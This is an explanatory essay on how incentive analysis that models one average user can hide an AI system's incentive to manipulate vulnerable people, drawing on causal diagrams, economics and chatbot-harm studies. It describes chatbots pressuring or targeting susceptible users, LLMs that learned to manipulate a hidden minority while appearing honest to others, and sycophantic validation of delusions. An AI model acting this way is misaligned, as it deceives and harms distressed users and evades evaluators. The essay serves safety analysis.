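# How models of a typical human hide the manipulation of vulnerable users

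## Incentive analysis and the person inside the model

Incentive analysis is a way of predicting what an artificial agent will do from its objective and surroundings, without examining its internal workings. The analyst writes down what the agent can do, what it can observe, what earns it reward and how these affect one another, then works out which actions would earn the most reward. AI safety researchers use the method to look for problems, including manipulation, before anyone builds the system. A system rewarded for a person's clicks, purchases or approval may earn more by changing the person. Analyzing that danger requires a model of the person, usually a single typical or averaged one. But people respond very differently to the same message, and a tactic that fails on most users may work on someone who is grieving, isolated, very young or confused.

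Incentive analysis predicts the behaviour of an agent that is good at achieving its goals. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) calls these predictions imperfect and assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. A chess player, for example, has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, whether the player is a person or a program and however the program works. A particular trained model may behave differently because its training never found a tactic that would increase its reward, or left it with habits that don't. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) lists limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment as other forces that shape behaviour. So if an analysis finds that a recommender would gain by upsetting its users, that is a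 good reason to test whether it does so, but not evidence that it does.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

Incentive analysis usually uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects with marked nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses of such models, including the study of agents that tamper with their own reward, recommenders that polarise their users, and what makes a system deceptive or manipulative.

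In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) diagram a system that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to get clicks. The smallest version of the diagram has three nodes, connected by arrows that may not form a loop. The posts, *D*, are a decision node, which the agent sets. The clicks, *U*, are a utility node, which the agent tries to maximize. The user's opinion, *O*, is a structure node, which the agent neither sets directly nor counts as reward. One arrow runs from posts to opinion, because reading posts can change the user's opinion. Another runs from opinion to clicks, because people's opinions affect what they click on. A third runs directly from posts to clicks.

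A fuller version of the diagram has separate nodes for the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. An arrow runs from the model to the posts, which are the decision node. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent has that information when it chooses. When the recommender chooses posts, it therefore has access to its model of the user but not to the user's actual opinions.

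So far the diagram holds no quantities. To put them in, the analyst gives every node except the decision a structural function, a rule that computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it plus a random term. In the three-node version these are

$$O = f^O(D, \varepsilon^O), \qquad U = f^U(D, O, \varepsilon^U).$$

The random terms, called exogenous variables, stand for everything the analyst left out. The decision has no function assigned to it until the agent adopts a policy, π, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. An optimal policy, π\*, is one with the highest expected utility.

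### Control, response and information

An instrumental control incentive on a variable is present when the agent's decision can change its expected utility by way of that variable. One way to picture it is to give the agent two copies of its decision. The first copy acts on the world only through the user's opinion, and the second acts in every other way. Keep the second copy fixed at the posts the agent really shows, and vary the first. If expected clicks move, the incentive is there. In symbols, for a variable *X* and the observations **pa**ᴰ that the agent has in front of it, every optimal policy must satisfy

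$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

for some alternative decision *d*. (The 2021 definition leaves "for some *d*" unstated; Carey and colleagues and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) write it out.) With opinion in the place of *X*, the left side is the number of clicks on the posts actually shown, from a user whose opinion is what the other posts, *d*, would have made it.

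A reply to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, an online critique of the example, gives numbers that fit this formula well. A recommender chooses five posts in advance, and the user leaves at the first one that doesn't appeal. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 50% and on a panda post with probability 40%, but after clicking on one panda post, the user comes to like pandas and clicks on every later one. Five cat posts therefore bring 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring 2, so the optimal policy is to show pandas. If *d* is the cat posts, the recommender still shows pandas, but the user's opinion of them doesn't change, and the average drops to 0.66. Since 0.66 differs from 2, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

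The graphical test needs no numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node, *D* → *X* → *U*, where each arrow may stand for several in a row. In the recommender's diagram, the influenced opinions and, trivially, the clicks lie on such a path. The original opinions do not, because the agent cannot affect them. When *X* is something in a person, the path is a way for the agent to influence that person. *MONA* (2025) uses the test to compare training methods. It shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while an agent trained by the MONA method has one only over the state and rewards of the current step.

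A response incentive concerns the opposite direction, from the world to the agent. It is present on *X* when every optimal policy reacts to *X*. Formally, for every optimal policy there is some value *x* and some setting ε of the random terms such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

where *D*ₓ is what the agent would decide if some outside hand set *X* to *x*. For the graphical test, delete every information link that adds nothing useful to the agent's other observations, then look for a directed path from *X* to the decision. Original opinions pass, since they shape the system's model of the user and the model shapes the posts. The designers want exactly that. Put grief where the opinions were, and the same path would let an optimal policy choose its posts according to whether a user is grieving.

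Value of information is the utility an agent gains from observing a variable before it decides. Write *V*\* for the best expected utility the agent can reach. Then *X* has value of information when

$$V^*(\text{with the link } X \to D) > V^*(\text{without it}).$$

The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect. Its graphical test uses d-separation, a standard rule for determining whether knowing one variable can be informative about another. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, but it stops at a node whose value is already known. The exception is a node where two arrows on the path point inward, which lets information through only if its value, or the value of one of its effects, is known. A diagram admits value of information for *X* if, with the link from *X* to the decision added, information can still travel between *X* and a utility node downstream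 of the decision once the decision and everything else the agent observes are known.

An agent can have a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information, and vice versa. Everitt and colleagues show this with a university's grade predictor, in an invented setting where race affects which high school an applicant attended and the school affects later grades. A predictor that sees the school has a response incentive on race, but race has no value of information because it adds nothing useful once the school is known. If the school is hidden, the predictor can no longer respond to race, but learning it would improve the predictions. This second case offers limited reassurance. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that an agent may partly infer a valuable variable it cannot see. Their example is a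 system that recommends calorie intake and estimates physical activity from a step count.

### What a path in the graph proves

All three tests determine what could be true of a diagram under some choice of structural functions. In the proof for control incentives, Carey and colleagues take a path from decision to utility, let each variable on it copy the one before, and set everything else to zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent does best by choosing 1, and it loses the whole reward if a 0 is fed through any variable on the path. These functions were chosen for the proof and need not describe real users. Another analyst could choose an opinion function that ignores the posts, which would remove the incentive without removing the arrow from the graph.

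A missing path is much stronger evidence, since it excludes the incentive under every choice of functions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore presents the graphical criteria as ways to rule incentives out. Neither result measures how strong an incentive is, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives. The results also don't show which way a system would push a variable. The formula for control contains only "≠", so a path through the user's mood is consistent with a recommender that profits from calm users or one that profits from angry users.

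Removing an agent's incentive to influence people does not stop it from influencing them, either. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Its reward then no longer depends on how its posts change the user's opinions. In the panda example, the redesigned agent would compare 0.97 with 0.66 and show cats. But posts still affect opinions, and if every available post is inflammatory, the user will end up inflamed whatever the agent's reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a starker example, in which an agent is rewarded only for acting at random. Changing people does not increase its reward, but its behaviour can still change them.

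A path from posts through opinion to clicks does not distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which also changes opinions, so the analyst has to decide which actions count as manipulative. Manipulation here means influencing people's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Honest persuasion offers reasons and evidence that people can weigh and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and treats manipulation as a harm in itself, even when nothing bad comes of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead emphasizes covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks cannot yet reliably separate support, legitimate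 persuasion and manipulation.

### Where assumptions about people enter

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as descriptive: given a causal graph, it yields the agent's incentives. Everitt and colleagues concede that the causal relationships must be known in advance, but note that many of them follow from the design of the agent and its objective. That is true of what the system observes and what it is rewarded for, because designers know both, but it is much less true of arrows that run through a human being. Drawing an arrow from posts to opinion allows that posts may change someone's opinion, while leaving it out assumes that they change no one's, and the graphical test will then rule out the incentive. Omitting a needed arrow is the more dangerous mistake, because an unneeded one causes at worst a false alarm.

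Once the arrows are drawn, the modeller still has to specify how opinion responds to posts and how clicks respond to opinion. A representative-human model, in which one human stands for all users, specifies this once for everyone. But if half the users would come to love pandas and the other half never would, one shared response function may describe neither half. The reply that supplied the panda numbers adds that the textbook recommender has a fairly accurate model of each user's opinions, whereas a real one would have to pool clicks from many users, perhaps sorting them into interest groups. So although the diagram appears to show one person, the recommender's model of that person would depend on data from many users.

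The least visible modelling choice is whether to include a node for differences between people. A person's type is the traits and current state that decide how they respond to the system, which could include loneliness and age. In a diagram with no node for type, these differences end up in the random terms, along with everything else the analyst left out. The definitions require those terms to be independent of one another, and each feeds a single node. Loneliness inside $\varepsilon^O$ can therefore change how a user's opinion moves, but it cannot also affect the user's messages, where the system might detect it. Without a node for type, nobody can test whether the system would gain from knowing that a user is lonely, or whether every optimal policy would respond to that loneliness.

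## How an average person hides a route of influence

A modeller can reduce a population of users to one human in two ways. An average-person model averages people's traits first and then asks how somebody with those traits would respond. An averaged-response model works out how every user would respond to each action and then averages the responses. Write *t* for a user's type, *q*(*t*) for the share of users who have it, and *p*(*d*, *t*) for the probability that a user of that type rewards action *d*. The average-person model uses

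$$p(d,\bar t), \qquad \bar t=\sum_t q(t)\,t,$$

while the averaged-response model uses

$$\bar p(d)=\sum_t q(t)\,p(d,t).$$

A model of a person with average traits gives the same result as a model that averages people's responses when those responses change linearly with the traits. Otherwise, the average-person model can be wrong about people whose responses the other model still includes in its average.

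A route of influence is a causal path from the system's action, through something in the person, to the system's reward. It can drop out of a representative-human model for five reasons. The modeller may omit an arrow, the mean trait may fall short of a threshold, opposite effects may cancel, a large effect on a few people may shrink to a small mean, or the model may leave the policy no way to depend on type. (This classification is a derivation made here from the definitions, not an established taxonomy.)

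### An example with two types of user

Suppose a chatbot earns one unit of reward whenever a user approves of its reply, and it can choose between two replies. The honest reply gives advice and the reasons for it. The pressuring reply warns users that they will be left to cope alone if they ignore the advice. Most people dislike the pressure, but a few give in and feel grateful.

| Type of user | Share of users | Approves honest reply | Approves pressuring reply |
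|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 98% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Susceptible | 2% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The approval rates are hypothetical, and the calculations that use them, here and below, were made for this example. The 2% comes from an experiment in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of those users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

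In the averaged-response model, honesty earns 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.794 per reply, and pressure earns 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.606. An analyst who looked only at these averages would conclude that the chatbot has nothing to gain from pressure. That conclusion would hold until a third of all users were susceptible, because when the susceptible share is *s*, honesty earns 0.80 − 0.30*s* and pressure earns 0.60 + 0.30*s*.

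### The typical person and the missing arrow

A modeller can leave susceptible users out of the analysis while drawing the causal graph, before estimating any numbers. A modeller who pictures a typical user may judge that a reply warning about coping alone would not change that user's state of mind, and so draw no arrow from the reply to the state of mind. But by the convention in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), a missing arrow means that the action affects nobody, so facts about typical people cannot justify leaving one out. The graph will rule out influence through the user's state of mind, however carefully the modeller later estimates approval rates.

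A premise about typical people also appears in the research literature. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an agent on an objective that ignores reward gained through a delicate part of the world, such as a user's preferences. The agent may still change that part as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the part is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable because "most people are able to think critically and independently" when influences pull in many directions.

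The premise could be true of most people and still leave the others unprotected. In the chatbot example, "most people" covers 98% of users, but the phrase would still be accurate if 49% were susceptible. Farquhar and colleagues present the premise as a hypothesis and accept that people's beliefs can be deliberately manipulated. They also call stability contingent, empirical and a matter of degree, and say it could fail because the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, might also radicalize them. The premise leaves out that the degree of stability may vary from person to person.

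Their simulation of a content recommender shows that including several types of user doesn't necessarily solve this. Its ten user types differ in which of ten article types they like, but they all grow more interested in whatever they see, and a single update rate sets how fast. Because they are all equally susceptible, the simulation still models influence on only one typical human.

### A mean below the threshold

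Even if the modeller draws the arrow, a model of an average person can miss the route when only people above some level of susceptibility respond. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) includes this pattern in a set of graphs of how effects can vary. Its example is a training program that works only for trainees who arrive with a minimum level of preparation.

Susceptibility to pressure could be scored from 0 to 10, with typical users at 1, susceptible users at 9 and the threshold at 5. If 2% of users are susceptible, the mean is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16. A person at 1.16 responds like a typical user, approving honest replies with probability 0.80 and pressuring ones with probability 0.60, so the susceptible users don't change the predicted behaviour. If they made up more than half the population, the average person would cross the threshold and the model would treat everybody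 as susceptible.

A model of the average person can also show influence where there is none. Gelman and colleagues graph a "sweet spot", as with a medical treatment that helps neither the healthiest patients, who don't need it, nor the sickest, for whom it comes too late. If half of a chatbot's users were at 1 and half at 9, and a tactic worked only between 4 and 6, the average person would be at 5 and would respond to the tactic, although no actual user would. An averaged-response model avoids both mistakes because it applies the threshold to each type before averaging.

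### Effects that cancel or shrink

An average effect of zero can hide effects on individuals. A table in *Causal Inference* lists twenty members of the family of Zeus and whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. The transplant kills six who would otherwise live, saves six who would otherwise die, and makes no difference to the other eight. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero even though the transplant determines whether twelve of them live.

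Alarming posts could have the same kind of effect on a recommender's audience. Suppose everyone approves of ordinary posts with probability 0.50, while half of the users approve of alarming posts with probability 0.70 and the other half with 0.30. Both kinds of post average 0.50, so a recommender that cannot tell the halves apart has no incentive to choose one over the other. One that can tell them apart would raise its average approval to 0.60 by sending alarming posts to the half that likes them and ordinary posts to the rest.

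The textbook points out that perfect cancellation is rare, and assumes for most purposes that it does not happen, so the case against averaging should not rest on it. Effects that only partly cancel can also make the average misleading. In the chatbot example, pressure lowers approval by 0.20 among typical users and raises it by 0.40 among susceptible ones. The average effect is −0.188, which is close to the typical user's response but has the wrong sign for susceptible users.

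More data on overall approval may not help. In the Zeus example, the complete distribution of outcomes is the same with and without transplants, so no statistic computed from each distribution separately can reveal the individual effects. A randomized trial also cannot measure how much those effects vary, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. An experimenter who has recorded a relevant trait can learn more. In another of the textbook's examples, transplants harm women and help men by equal amounts, which the experimenter can see by comparing the sexes.

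When only a few people respond and the rest are indifferent, the average effect is small instead of zero. Gelman and colleagues show that an average effect of 0.1 can come from the same small effect on everyone or from a large effect on a few, such as a promotion that works only on customers who know about it. If typical users in the chatbot example instead approve of both replies with probability 0.80, pressuring everybody raises average approval from 0.794 to 0.802. The averaged-response model includes this gain of 0.008, but someone analyzing the chatbot's incentives could easily dismiss it or fail to detect it. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, an experiment would need roughly 40,000 users in each arm, or about 20 if it could recruit only susceptible users.

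A small average can also lead designers to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose they penalize the chatbot 0.01 for every pressuring reply, slightly more than the average gain. Pressuring every user then brings a net loss, but a pressuring reply to a susceptible user still brings a net gain of 0.39. To remove that incentive, the penalty would have to exceed 0.40, fifty times the average gain.

### One reply for everyone

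Return to the original approval rates. The averages of 0.794 and 0.606 are correct, and they correctly identify the better reply for a chatbot that must treat everyone alike. A model with no node for type builds in that restriction, because the policy has no type to depend on. Without the restriction, the chatbot can choose the best reply for each type before anyone averages:

$$V_{\text{same}}=\max_d \sum_t q(t)\,p(d,t)=0.794,$$

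$$V_{\text{type}}=\sum_t q(t)\max_d p(d,t)=0.98(0.80)+0.02(0.90)=0.802.$$

The best policy for a chatbot that knows each user's type is therefore to be honest with the 98% and pressure the 2%. Knowing the type can't lower the best attainable reward, since the chatbot could ignore it. Here it raises that reward by 0.008, which is the value of information of the user's type, as Everitt and colleagues define it. The whole gain comes from the susceptible users, whose approval rises by 0.40 while everyone else's stays the same. As long as fewer than a third of users are susceptible, the gain is 0.40 times their share. If 20% were susceptible, honesty toward everyone would earn 0.74, pressure toward everyone 0.66, and the targeted policy 0.82.

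The averaged-response model can still meet the formal test for a control incentive. Suppose the reply affects approval only through the user's state of mind. Averaged over all users, expected approval is 0.794 for an honest reply and 0.606 for pressure. Because these values differ, the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind, but the incentive looks benign because the honest reply is best. If the chatbot observes that a user is susceptible, however, expected approval is 0.50 for an honest reply and 0.90 for pressure, so the incentive favours pressure.

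A post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* distinguishes population-based decisions, which aim for the best average effect, from personalized decisions, which aim for the best effect on the individual. The advantages it describes for personalizing hold when the decision-maker wants what the individual wants. A chatbot trained on approval also gains from personalizing, whether or not the user does. An analyst who works only with average effects is studying population-based decisions, even if the system makes personalized ones.

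### The representative individual in economics

Economists have long disputed whether one person can stand for many. Macroeconomic models commonly treat all consumers as a single "representative" one, who maximizes utility and whose choices equal everyone's combined. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified and usually leads to misleading conclusions. His first objection is that people who each choose consistently may form a group that doesn't, picking *x* over *y* on one occasion and *y* over *x* on another. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that this can happen even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

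Kirman also objects that a representative who matches the group today may not match it after a policy change, because the change affects people differently. He cites a study of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. New requirements affect only some investors, so the single investor who represented the market before the change no longer does.

The chatbot example has the same difficulty. The averaged human approves honest replies with probability 0.794 and pressuring ones with probability 0.606, so if 2% of the replies are pressuring, the model predicts an approval rate of 0.790. This is right if the chatbot sends the pressuring replies to users at random. If it sends them to the susceptible users, the real rate is 0.802, which no mixture of replies to the averaged human could produce.

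In Kirman's most striking example, which he credits to the economist Michael Jerison, two consumers face two situations with different prices and incomes, and each prefers what they can buy in the second. It is possible to construct a single consumer with ordinary preferences who would buy exactly their combined purchases in each situation, yet this consumer prefers the first. The totals don't show how the goods were divided between the two people, so preferences reconstructed from them can contradict those of everyone they are supposed to represent. The average in the chatbot example, by comparison, ranks replies correctly for 98% of users.

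The practical importance of this problem is less clear. One version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* acknowledges that small changes in people's preferences remove the contradiction in the known examples. But the misstatement can be large. In the same paper, Jerison describes a community with equal incomes in which a price doubles. To compensate all the consumers, total income has to be 50% higher than the representative would require. He also gives conditions that exclude errors of this size, for instance that each consumer's share of income is fixed and that people buy more of every good as they grow richer. In *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, Jerison (2023) proves that a representative consumer can exist even when the distribution of income is not optimal by any measure of social welfare. These results concern prices and incomes, so we can't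 use them to estimate how often such a reversal would occur among a chatbot's users.

Kirman's last objection is that anyone who tests a representative-agent model is testing both a theory of behaviour and the assumption that one individual can stand for everyone, so if the test fails, either could be at fault. A passed safety test is ambiguous in a similar way. If an experiment finds that pressure does not raise average approval, pressure may work on nobody, or it may work on too few people to move the average.

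Kirman does report two cases, identified by the economist Thomas Stoker, in which a representative makes some sense. In one, individuals base their decisions only on aggregate quantities. In the other, they all react to a change by the same amount. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, derive a precise requirement for people who each receive their own allocation *x*. If a representative with the same kind of utility function is to evaluate the average allocation, everyone's utility must have the form

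$$V(x;a)=c\cdot x+h(a),$$

where *a* is the person's type. Type may raise or lower utility, but it cannot change how somebody reacts to *x*. Economists almost never use utility functions of this form. If it applied to the chatbot, some users could approve of everything more often than others, but pressure would have to change everybody's approval by the same amount. Instead it raises one group's approval by 0.40 and lowers the other's by 0.20.

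### When averaging does no harm

If everyone reacted by the same amount, the same reply would earn the most from every user, and the chatbot would gain nothing by learning a user's type. This also holds when reactions differ in size, as long as the same reply earns the most from every type. For example, if susceptible users approved of pressuring replies with probability 0.49 instead of 0.90, the chatbot would do best by replying honestly whether or not it knew each user's type.

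Even when the best reply depends on the person, averaging is harmless, but only if the modeller averages the responses correctly, the policy cannot vary by person, and the question is only about the total. Under these conditions, there are good practical reasons to use averages. Gelman and colleagues note that a randomized experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect but cannot measure the effect on each individual. Estimating how an effect differs between groups can take sixteen times as many participants as estimating the average.

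Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which uses people's choices between pairs of responses to learn how to score them. Those choices can depend on facts that the reward model never receives, such as who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method then ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility.

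Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by twenty for each of the others. The average gain is 3.2 units, yet users prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. A designer who treats a learned reward model as the averaged human may therefore be mistaken.

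Except for some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Susceptible users break this condition. If approval probability is used as a measure of utility, they are 0.294 below the average for honest replies and 0.294 above it for pressuring ones. The ranking still holds here only because honest replies have the higher average and 98% of users favor them.

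A system can vary its policy by person only if it observes something that distinguishes people before it acts. A health agency that prints one leaflet for a whole city cannot pressure only the readers who would give in. A chatbot reads each user's messages before it replies, and those messages may reveal something about the user's type, even if imprecisely. The designers may intend one policy for everybody, but unless they control what the system can observe and how it may use that information, the averaged-response model describes what they intend, which may not be the system's best policy.

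Whether an average is safe to use depends on the question, even when the other two conditions hold. An operator who wants to forecast total approvals can safely use one, and could almost ignore targeting. If a million users each receive one reply, the targeted policy brings 8,000 more approvals than honesty toward everyone, an increase of 1%. The targeted policy also puts pressure on all 20,000 susceptible users.

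## Influence through distress, mental illness and loneliness

The susceptible 2% in the chatbot example are hypothetical. Among real users, acute distress, psychosis, mania, insecure attachment and loneliness can each give a chatbot a way to influence someone. Researchers know a fair amount about what chatbots do in these conversations but less about what happens to the users afterward. They usually have to infer the system's reward from users' ratings or the time users spend with it.

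### Acute distress

Suppose a woman whose relationship is falling apart asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulating her. The chatbot declares that he is and drafts a message ending the relationship. She is exhausted and glad to hand over the decision, so she sends it. The next day she returns, grateful, to ask what to do about his reply, and the system gains a second conversation.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found exchanges of this kind among 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations, from none to severe, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The models also rated four conditions that might make such distortion more likely: vulnerability (a crisis,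 a major upheaval or isolation), attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and deference to it as an authority.

Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and severe potential for distorting reality in about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%). Anthropic's summary of the research puts moderate vulnerability at about 1 in 55, so moderate and severe cases together make up roughly 2% of conversations. The susceptible share in the chatbot example is also 2%, but the two figures aren't interchangeable, because a person in distress may dislike pressure as much as anyone, and one person may hold many conversations.

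The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each of the four conditions, but distress may not be the cause. People in crisis tend to ask about relationships and health, and Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The same model also rated both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could raise both scores.

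A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. A chatbot that confirms a user's theory about a government plot gets a severe rating even if the user doesn't take the answer seriously. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This figure is probably an underestimate, because transcripts of single conversations don't show what people did afterwards.

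The evidence on reward comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher approval rate than the sample as a whole. Approval fell below the overall rate when users had evidently acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with regret, but stayed above it when they had adopted a false belief. A system rewarded for approval would therefore receive some correction for bad advice, but none for contributing to a false belief that the user still holds.

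Users choose which conversations to rate, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Raw approval ratings may also overstate how much training rewards distorting replies. When Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) on 360 invented prompts, it did not favour such replies much, but it did not discourage them either.

Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance. A chatbot can therefore earn their approval by giving them what they ask for, without imposing anything. Firm direction isn't always wrong, though. Sharma and colleagues note that in an acute crisis, a person's immediate safety should come before concern for their independence.

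### Psychosis and mania

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often in the form of delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Someone in the early stages may see the same van outside two days in a row and suspect surveillance. If a chatbot treats the suspicion as well founded, its reply seems like a second opinion, and the user becomes more certain and looks for more signs to report. Mania involves elevated mood, urgency and little need for sleep. A manic user may bring a grand plan to the chatbot at three in the morning, and enthusiastic replies may keep the user awake and working on it. In both cases, the conversations are long and the user appreciates the chatbot's replies.

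*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a real conversation about whether AI is sentient, in which the user offered articles and other people's accounts as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others were trying to suppress.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports of harm gathered by a support group, about half from users and half from people who knew them. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. Grandiose delusions outnumbered persecutory ones by 58 to 35, which might reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. These figures don't estimate how common such harm is, because the reports came from people who believed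 a chatbot had caused harm and chose to report it, and nobody verified their accounts.

Only 11 of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, while 45% described a suspected first episode of a new mental illness. Incomplete reports may explain part of this gap, but a modeller who defined vulnerable users by diagnosis would probably miss many of these people. A person's state can also change within days. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis centred on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot, after a 36-hour sleep deficit and renewed exposure to stimulants.

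Researchers have not settled whether chatbots cause any of this. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) sets out two explanations. In the first, user and chatbot reinforce each other's false statements, and the user's conviction grows with each exchange. In the second, the delusion would have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot replied. A transcript full of agreement is consistent with both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the effects of agreement with those of other replies, and the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, is often ineffective.

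The two explanations imply different incentives. If replies don't affect the delusion, the causal diagram has no arrow from reply to belief, so the system has no control incentive on the belief. It could still earn approval by agreeing with a belief the user already held, which requires only a response incentive.

Chatbots learn to agree with users partly because users reward agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If this is right, people without a mental illness could also spiral into delusion, though less easily than people with psychosis.

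The number of people at risk could be large even if their share is tiny. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that, in a given week in 2025, 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If 0.07% of users were susceptible in the chatbot example, targeting them would raise average approval by only 0.0003.

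### When support feeds an illness

Telling people that their worry is understandable usually calms them, and they move on, but validation can also help sustain a mental illness. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an intrusive thought creates doubt, reassurance relieves it briefly, and the relief teaches the person to seek reassurance again. A depressed person who hears that it is fine to cancel plans may withdraw further from people who could help. A person with psychosis can become certain of a suspicion when someone agrees with it.

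Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Their test for it, SIM-VAIL, uses three language models: one plays the user, another is the chatbot under test, and another scores the chatbot's replies. The simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment. He or she also has one of six intents:

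- to have a belief validated
- to get reassurance that makes avoidance easier
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally
- to play down symptoms
- to get permission or help for a risky action
- to glorify suffering or an extreme mental state

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply.

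The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, less so with depression or insecure attachment, and least with OCD. Among the intents, glorification, dependence and risky action drew the worst replies, and reassurance the best. But the effect of an intent depended on the vulnerability. OCD profiles were generally low-risk, except when the user sought emotional dependence or help with a risky action. Averaging over intents would hide that exception. The low ranking of OCD may also understate the risk, because reassurance harms through repetition and ten turns may be too few to show it.

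As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents. The chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning, so the intents alone cannot explain the results. The chatbots received only the simulated users' messages, without any diagnosis.

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis, and it appeared earlier when users sought dependence or glorification. Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the unaltered conversation. Testing one reply at a time would miss this effect of earlier replies on later ones.

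Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, whose newer model, Grok 4, had the worst score of all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. When an OpenAI model played both user and judge, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. The scores suggest that developers can reduce the behaviour, but they don't describe current chatbots because companies have since replaced these models.

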